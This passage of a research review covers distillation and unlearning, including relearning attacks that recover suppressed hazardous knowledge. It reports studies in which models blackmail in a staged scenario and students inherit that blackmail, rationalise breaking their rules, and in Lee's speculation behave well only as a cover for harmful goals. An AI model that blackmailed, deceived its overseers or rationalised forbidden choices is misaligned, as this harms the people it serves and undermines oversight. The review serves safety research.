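One commenter on the post questioned how much unlearning adds to ordinary data filtering. If RMU makes a model produce noise on harmful text and leaves its other predictions unchanged, the suppressed teacher acts as a filter, and a separate classifier could do the same job. Lee's co-author replied that small changes in the predictions on harmless text might also matter, but the team had not tested this.

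### Knowledge that leaks through the probabilities

A model's output probabilities can reveal an ability that the model doesn't display. The *distillation robustifies unlearning* post gives the example of a company with data centres in two cities, one of them secret. The developer removes every sentence about the secret centre from the transfer set but keeps a harmless sentence about the public one. Where that sentence names the city, the teacher gives a high probability to both cities. A student that matches the full distribution learns the secret location, although no text it trained on mentions it.

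In a preliminary experiment, the researchers removed the forget data from the transfer set without suppressing the ability in the teacher, and the student still did well on the forget data. Removing the forget data was enough with English and Korean, probably because Korean words are rarely plausible in an English sentence. In another test, they suppressed a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees. Its student relearned the ability easily, which a student trained on filtered stories would not have done. Trees can appear in almost any children's story, so the teacher's remaining predictions probably still contained information about them.

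Memorised facts can also pass through probabilities. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) studied a linear classifier that had memorised the labels of structureless random inputs, so no general rule could predict them. The student received the teacher's logits for only part of the data. A linear student needs only as many independent inputs as there are input dimensions to recover its teacher's weights. It then also reproduces the labels that the teacher memorised for inputs the student never saw.

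These cases limit the converse result. A fresh student fails to acquire an ability only if the information is missing from the teacher's outputs on the transfer set, including the small probabilities. Sampled tokens can hide more of that information than the full probabilities do, as they did for the skill that Dubiński and colleagues transferred through unrelated text.

In a later post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee proposes a further use for distillation. If a model behaves well only as a cover for harmful goals, distilling it into a fresh student might transfer the good behaviour without the goals. Lee calls the explanation speculative, and Lee and colleagues did not train such a model in their experiments. Lee also assumes that hidden traits don't transfer between models that started from different weights, but some of the earlier experiments with unrelated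 text found weak transfer between such models.

### Overwriting part of the weights first

Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper method, which they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It has three steps:

1. Suppress the ability with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Damage a copy of the suppressed model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
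3. Distil the undamaged suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy regains 95% of its teacher's performance on the abilities to keep.

The damaged copy's weights are

θ = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

where N is a set of random initial weights, α controls the amount of damage and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the copy is the suppressed model, and with α = β = 1 it is a fresh network. In the main tests β was 0.1, so most of the damage came from shrinking. For example, at α = 0.6 a weight of 0.50 combined with a random value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212.

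With more damage, the copy relearned the removed ability more slowly, but distillation took longer. For Korean, α = 0.2 gave a noticeable improvement, while multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. Distillation after damage at α = 0.6 used about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the language experiment and 20% in arithmetic. The strongest setting resisted relearning as well as the oracle, using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch on filtered data. Using around 30% of the retraining compute gave about half of the oracle's advantage over a suppressed model.

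A commenter on the post called these results underwhelming because they had hoped for near-perfect robustness with 1% of the compute used in pretraining. The researchers were also surprised that full distillation took as much compute as pretraining. They suggest that a temperature other than 1 might have sped it up, or that they had stopped pretraining too early, which would make distillation look worse by comparison. The losses support the second suggestion. The full model's English loss of 4.94 means that it gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.7% on average (the geometric mean), which is poor for a language model.

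Starting close to the teacher's weights helped the student in Stanton and colleagues' mixing experiment, but in UNDO starting farther away is better, because the suppressed model's weights still contain the ability the developer wants to remove.

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. They used the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and tested biology and cybersecurity. With α = 0.25 and no noise, UNDO made the models slower to relearn, but their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88 points on average. Greater damage was much harder to repair:

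| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers distilled on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Google had used for pretraining, and think a developer with the original data could do better. In their test, UNDO balanced resistance against lost knowledge only about as well as other methods did, so the clear advantage it had on small models has not been shown on a realistic one.

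### Suppression in larger models

Later studies of larger models confirm that matching or suppressing behaviour can leave an ability easy to recover. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) used Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that had learned facts about invented authors. The control was never trained on the facts to be forgotten. The table shows how much of the forgotten material could be extracted from the 3-billion-parameter models before and after a relearning attack that mixed forgotten and retained data. Lower scores are better.

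| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Suppressed with RMU | 0.054 | 0.755 |
| Suppressed with NPO, which treats the facts as rejected answers | 0.082 | 0.281 |
| Forget-related weights set to zero | 0.068 | 0.147 |

Before the attack, the RMU model revealed slightly less than the control, but afterwards it revealed nine times as much. This resembles Lee's experiment, except that Chen and colleagues compared the models by a single score and did not train one to match the other's outputs. Deleting weights resisted the attack much better than RMU or NPO, but the model scored 0.499 on retained knowledge, compared with 0.658 for the control. Chen and colleagues also found that the location of the changed weights predicted resistance better than the total distance the weights had moved. This is consistent with the *bitter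 lessons* post, which argues that removal requires enough damage to the weights but that such damage does not guarantee it.

Models trained on filtered data, which approximate an oracle, usually resist relearning for longer than suppressed models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that they withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn medical knowledge as a suppressed model with 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many, so the gap depends heavily on the filter.

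A model can be more resistant than an oracle. *DETER* (2026) reports that filtering documents and actively suppressing the unwanted knowledge throughout pretraining more than doubled resistance to fine-tuning compared with filtering alone or RMU. These studies compare suppression with filtering, so the claim that distillation into a fresh student removes a suppressed ability still rests mainly on Lee's models of 100 and 300 million parameters.

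### What relearning speed measures

Relearning speed is an imperfect probe because it depends on how a model's weights are scaled as well as on what the model has learned. As the first section showed, multiplying an attention head's W_Q by c and dividing its W_K by c leaves its outputs unchanged. But training updates the two matrices separately. Measured in the original weights, each gradient step on W_K becomes c² times as large, and each step on W_Q becomes 1/c² times as large. With c = 8, these factors are 64 and 1/64.

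Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned them for 293 steps on WMDP's biology questions, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | c | Median steps to 60% training accuracy | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
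| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling did not change any model's outputs before the attack, but it made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one, and made the unfiltered model learn them more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance attributed to filtering is an artefact of how the weights are scaled. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap on new questions, and the comparison is between the rescaled filtered model and the original unfiltered model, which an attacker could also rescale. A 293-step run is also weak evidence about resistance over 10,000 steps.

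Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that an ability is gone. In a smaller experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on a task and then suppressed what it had learned. The suppressed model took about 252 steps to relearn the task, compared with 75 for a model that had never trained on it. Yet in one run, rescaling the suppressed model cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25.

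This also complicates Lee's results. Trying ten learning rates corrects for a difference in the overall scale of the weights, but not in the scale of some weights relative to others. The fresh student and the student that started from the full model may differ in both respects. UNDO also shrinks the weights before distillation, so part of its benefit may come from their scale and not from the loss of the ability.

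Other probes can help separate recall from new learning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a method that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger introduced in 2024, which fine-tunes the model on paragraphs related to the removed concept but leaves out the answers to the test questions. Any answers the model recovers must come largely from knowledge already in its weights. Lee's attacks trained directly on the removed ability, so they needed the oracle to show how much a model would learn from the attack alone.

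Researchers can also look for the information inside the model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a small model in four places to stop it from producing a memorised secret, but a probe of the edited model's internal activity still detected the secret perfectly. Direct training on the secret restored it in one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model, although those counts alone could mean that one fact is easy to learn.

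## Case studies: what students of working models inherit

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the trait or ability they then looked for in the student. But developers often train new models on the answers of existing ones, whose habits they did not choose and may not have noticed. Several reports from 2026 trace such habits from teacher to student, and two more measure how much small classifiers copy the mistakes of the large ones they replace.

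### Three habits of Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* examines which stage of training gives Gemini, Google's family of language models, its safety-relevant behaviour. The researchers took a Gemini model that had only been pretrained and applied supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example prompts and answers. They found that most of the behaviour appeared without any later stage such as reinforcement learning, but warned that this might not hold for other model families.

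In a follow-up from June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, the team studied three habits that Gemini had and other models lacked:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The test asks for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counts how often the model expresses doubt.
- Blackmail occurs in a staged scenario in which the model has an opportunity to use compromising information as a threat.
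- Distress is negative emotion in the model's replies when a tester repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. An automated grader rates it from 0 to 10.

The researchers changed only the teacher. The student was always the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash, and the prompts were the same 10,000, chosen at random from Olmo 3's training data. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written the original answers in that data, which served as one set. The researchers generated three more sets with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

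The student acquired date confusion and blackmail from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not from Olmo's data. Tests with Kimi and GLM answers confirmed that this was not a quirk of Olmo's data, so the difference must come from the answers. The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often, so they were not simply copying them. Distress, by contrast, fell when the Olmo prompts replaced Google's own and hardly depended on the choice of teacher.

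Google DeepMind counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different initial weights. This difference rules out only the strong form of subliminal learning, which requires the models to share initial weights. In experiments with Catholicism and Stalin, LASR Labs had already transferred preferences between unrelated models through ordinary prose.

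### Replacing answers worked and deleting them did not

One remedy is to delete the training examples that show the habit. The DeepMind team tested this on 734 prompts where the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date, and on 540 where either answer involved role-play. The first group controlled date confusion, and the second controlled blackmail.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Habit in the student |
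|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | Almost as strong as with no filter |

An Olmo answer shows the student another way to respond to that kind of prompt. Deleting the prompt instead leaves the student to generalise from thousands of other Gemini answers, which apparently still teach it to respond as Gemini would. The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, so a student that learns to play roles also learns to blackmail. They could not tell whether the student infers a whole character from Gemini's answers or generalises from mild examples that no filter would catch.

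Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. Including Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts made students blackmail more often, even though Olmo supplied the other 99% of the data. Those prompts all came from a safety dataset, and Gemini or Olmo had refused each one. Students trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity to blackmail slightly less often, but that doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because they were also the least likely to use the opportunity when they noticed it. The team calls its results preliminary and published most of them as charts.

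In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) repeated the work with open models from different developers and reported the rates. In the blackmail test, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run, and the student was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Conmy trained the student on Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts drawn from the same Olmo distribution.

| Nemotron student | Blackmail rate |
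|---|---|
| Before training on Gemma's answers | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same prompts answered by Qwen3.5 9B | 8.7% |

The replacement teacher, Qwen3.5 9B, blackmailed in 2% of runs, so replacing the answers removed most of the behaviour. Transfer also depended on the student. A pretrained Qwen model with 9 billion parameters hardly ever blackmailed after the same training, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was too small to follow the scenario.

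Distress passed from Gemma 3 27B to the pretrained Qwen model, but weakly. Conmy deleted the 1,011 of 20,000 answers that a grader scored 1 or more out of 10 for negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 in the distress test, higher than a student of a Llama teacher. Combining several grader passes removed almost twice as many answers but lowered the average only to 0.63. Most of the student's scores above zero were low, and its replies were much milder than its teacher's.

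Conmy also tested whether the student was imitating Gemma's reputation, since pretraining data may describe Gemma as easily upset and a model that identifies as Gemma may act accordingly. Deleting every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but its answers showed just as much distress.

### Whether censorship passes

In July 2026, the vendor CTGT reported the opposite outcome for political censorship. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) describes training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens politically sensitive answers about China.

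To measure censorship, they wrote 152 pairs of questions. One question in each pair concerns a sensitive event in China and the other a similar event elsewhere. For example, one pair covers the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairs help distinguish a model that avoids all difficult subjects from one that avoids only China's. Four language models from different American companies graded each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The table gives the averages for the 76 pairs on core political topics.

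| Model | Questions about China | Matched questions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected answers | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |

The student taught by DeepSeek became better at financial reasoning and was no more censored than the original model. With the other 76 pairs included, which covered politically significant economic events, the teacher's gap was 32 points and the three GPT-OSS models' gaps were between 2.6 and 3.9 points.

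The matched questions and the untaught model make this a well-controlled measurement, but CTGT has an interest in the result because it promotes its own distilled finance model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* points out that the finding strengthens the case for American companies to use cheap Chinese models or distil from them. CTGT published its questions and grading code, but its *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* offers the weights of only a smaller model with 20 billion parameters. Outsiders can use the 120-billion-parameter model only through a website.

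A reader of that announcement objected that the result was obvious because the training data came from such a narrow domain. The study's other main finding adds to this doubt, since on every training seed the student trained on its own corrected answers did as well at financial reasoning as the one trained on DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's answers taught the student no skill that it couldn't get from its own, they may also have been a poor way to transfer anything else.

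Conmy did find that censorship transferred from teacher to student in a different pair of models. The teacher, Qwen3.5 9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student, a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, denied about 1% before distillation. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training examples as sensitive in relation to China, and a student trained without them still denied about 35% of the facts.

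Conmy then added 660 prompts about China to the training data. When Qwen answered them, the student's denial rate rose to 48%, and when Gemma 3 answered them, it fell to about 5%. As with blackmail, a small number of answers from another teacher produced a reduction that deletion could not.

A lack of material about China therefore can't explain CTGT's result by itself, because Conmy's filtered data lacked it too. But Conmy's prompts covered many subjects, and early follow-up work suggests that general political content among them may carry the censorship. A finance dataset would contain much less political content. The students also differed. GPT-OSS had already been trained to answer questions, including ones about China, while the pretrained Llama model probably had few settled habits and learned how to answer almost entirely from Qwen.

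### Rationalised rule-breaking

Motivated reasoning in a language model means writing plausible justifications for a choice that its instructions forbid. Koghuashvili's post *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (November 30, 2026) reports that students pick it up from a teacher's answers. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5 9B already trained to favour gambles over guaranteed outcomes, and it sometimes rationalised choosing the gamble. The model was built for research, not public use, but it represents a common situation in which reinforcement learning gives a model a bad habit and developers then train other models on its answers.

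Koghuashvili trained six Qwen3.5 9B students on reasoning and final answers. Three learned from the altered teacher and three from the original Qwen model, which served as a control. Each teacher supplied three kinds of data:

- dilemmas in which either option was allowed
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with the rule

Students of the altered teacher could learn to rationalise breaking the rule even from dilemmas in which no answer would have broken one. A filter for violations would find nothing to remove. The dilemmas still involved gambles, though, so the student could learn the teacher's preference for gambles directly and apply it later when a rule forbade them. This is a shorter step than the one from role-play to blackmail.

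The effect also appeared in students based on Gemma 4 12B and on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The Qwen students had the same pretrained weights as their teacher, which could have helped them. The Gemma and Llama students did not, so shared weights cannot explain the effect in those models.

### Jet classifiers: mistakes inherited and removed

Measuring how closely one language model copies another's habits is hard because an automated grader has to judge each answer. With classifiers, researchers can count the inputs on which teacher and student make the same mistake. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, introduced in the section on image classifiers, counts these shared mistakes for classifiers that decide whether a jet of particles came from a top quark.

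*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* pairs each of six teachers with each of five small students of about 200,000 parameters. The students trained on 1.2 million labelled jets, and each was also trained without a teacher using the same recipe. The researchers set every classifier to accept half of the top-quark jets, then counted how many of the roughly 200,000 other jets in the test set it wrongly accepted. The table gives the averages for two of the 30 pairs.

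| Teacher and student | Wrongly accepted jets that the teacher rejects: student alone | With distillation | Wrongly accepted jets that the teacher also accepts: student alone | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest teacher (fine-tuned ParT), Transformer student | 303 | 100 | 211 | 235 |
| Weakest teacher (ParT), LorentzNet student | 178 | 76 | 311 | 378 |

Distillation from the strongest teacher removed 203 of the Transformer student's mistakes and added 24 new ones. Distillation from the weakest teacher removed 102 of the LorentzNet student's mistakes and added 67, a much less favourable result from a teacher that made more mistakes.

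Students picked up the added mistakes from their own teachers. When two teachers disagreed about a jet, a student was more likely to accept it wrongly if its own teacher did. The student also needed enough capacity to copy its teacher. A Transformer student with about a thousand parameters matched its teacher no more closely than one trained without a teacher, and it was no more accurate.

The strongest teacher wrongly accepted about 310 jets, and a Transformer student that had never learned from it accepted 211 of them, or about two thirds. Distillation raised the share to about three quarters, and only that increase can be attributed to the teacher. The study covers one task with two classes and one loss with fixed settings.

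### Traffic classifiers: telling one teacher from another

*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) uses a stricter control. These classifiers identify the web service behind an encrypted connection from the size, timing and direction of its packets. Abbasi trained two teachers of nearly equal accuracy, an ensemble of five networks and a single wider network, and distilled each into the same student with 101,000 parameters. The data came from the Czech national research network in 2022. The tests ran up to 35 weeks after training, and Abbasi fixed ten hypotheses before computing any test results.

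Each model scores every connection by how unfamiliar it looks, which helps operators notice new services. Abbasi compared the models' scores by rank correlation. A student trained without a teacher had a correlation of 0.749 with the ensemble and 0.707 with the wide network. The 0.042 difference probably arose because an ensemble's scores are closer to an average model's. Abbasi subtracted this baseline before giving a teacher credit for any resemblance.

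Whether the students inherited anything specific to their teachers depended on the temperature. At temperature 4, the ensemble's student moved toward its own teacher by 0.007 and the wide network's student by 0.026. The wide network's student still resembled the ensemble more in absolute terms, so a comparison without the baseline would have given the wrong teacher. At temperature 1, which gave the best accuracy, the shifts were 0.001 and zero. The teachers were about 96% accurate, so their outputs at that temperature were nearly hard labels.

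The shift of 0.007 is small, since an untaught student's preference between two equally good members of the ensemble typically differs by 0.006 through chance. The effect was clearer in later tests, where students of two networks that differed only in their random seed each moved toward their own teacher by about 0.02. A student trained only on the ensemble's top answers did not move, so the effect depends on the soft probabilities.

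Students also inherited unwanted behaviour. Abbasi measured how well a model detects unknown services by the probability that it ranks a random known connection as more familiar than a random unknown one. For new services that resembled known ones, the student trained without a teacher scored 0.846, the ensemble teacher scored 0.805 and the student distilled at temperature 4 scored 0.788. In another test, the teacher trained with an artificial clue to the right answer and became overconfident. Its student never received the clue but became more overconfident than the student of an ordinary teacher. The student's detection of unknown services improved slightly, so calibration can worsen while detection improves.

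Distillation looked more effective when measured with a detector that uses internal activity instead of logits. The ensemble scored 0.073 better than the untaught student, and distillation at temperature 4 gave the student all of this advantage. But label smoothing improved the student slightly more, so it did not need the teacher to acquire the ability. This resembles the gains from uniform targets in the control experiments.

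All the students lost accuracy over 35 weeks, with scores (averaged over services) falling from about 0.90 to 0.69. The wide network's student still resembled its teacher in all 18 test periods, while the ensemble's student clearly resembled its teacher in only nine. Abbasi had expected the small student to lose its ability to detect unknown services faster than the ensemble, but the gap between them narrowed. The data cover one network in one year, and most of the test periods overlap.

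### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the transfer set covered | What teacher and student shared | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash | General prompts | Model family, not initial weights | Same student with other teachers | Date confusion and blackmail passed |
| Gemma to Nemotron | General prompts | No known weights | Student before training | Blackmail passed |
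| Gemma to Qwen | General prompts, distress removed | No known weights | Student of a Llama teacher | Distress passed weakly |
| Qwen to Llama | General prompts, China-sensitive examples removed | No known weights | Student before training | Censorship passed |
| DeepSeek to GPT-OSS | Financial reasoning | No known weights | Student before training, and one trained on its own answers | Censorship did not pass |
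| Altered Qwen to Qwen | Dilemmas, some mixed with everyday tasks | Pretrained weights | Students of the original Qwen | Rationalising passed |
| Jet classifiers | Labelled jets | Task and training data | Same student without a teacher | Some mistakes passed, more disappeared |
| Traffic classifiers | Labelled connections | Task and training data | Same student without a teacher, and a second teacher | Scores and overconfidence passed at temperature 4 |

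In the language-model cases, students picked up the teacher's habits when the transfer set covered many kinds of request, or the kind of situation where the habit appears. The one clear failure had a narrow transfer set. Students did not need to share weights with the teacher. But this pattern comes from a handful of reports, most of them informal posts, and researchers chose the traits because they had already noticed them in the teacher.

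An untaught model is a weaker control when the student is a language model than when it is a classifier. A pretrained Llama model continues text and has not learned to answer questions, so its 1% denial rate may partly reflect how it responds to questions in general. The DeepMind and Koghuashvili experiments avoid this problem by comparing students that differ only in their teacher.

Swapping one teacher's answers for another's can identify a group of prompts that matters, but it does not explain why a trait passed to the student, because the two teachers' answers differ in tone, length, reasoning and opinions. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) separates steps in a distilled model's reasoning that came from the teacher from steps the student could already produce and distillation made more common. It finds that students use the teacher's steps on new problems, and that these steps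 correlate with their performance. This method identifies which steps came from the teacher, but not which training examples taught them.

Pretraining adds another uncertainty, because a student may already have some of the habit before distillation. The pretrained Qwen model was already censored on Chinese subjects, so Conmy used Llama for that test. The pretrained Qwen model also identified itself as Qwen more often than other pretrained models do, probably because of training before its release.

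The disagreement over censorship is easier to test. Training Conmy's Llama student on CTGT's finance data, and CTGT's GPT-OSS student on Qwen's answers to general prompts, would help show whether the subject matter or the student model caused the results to differ.
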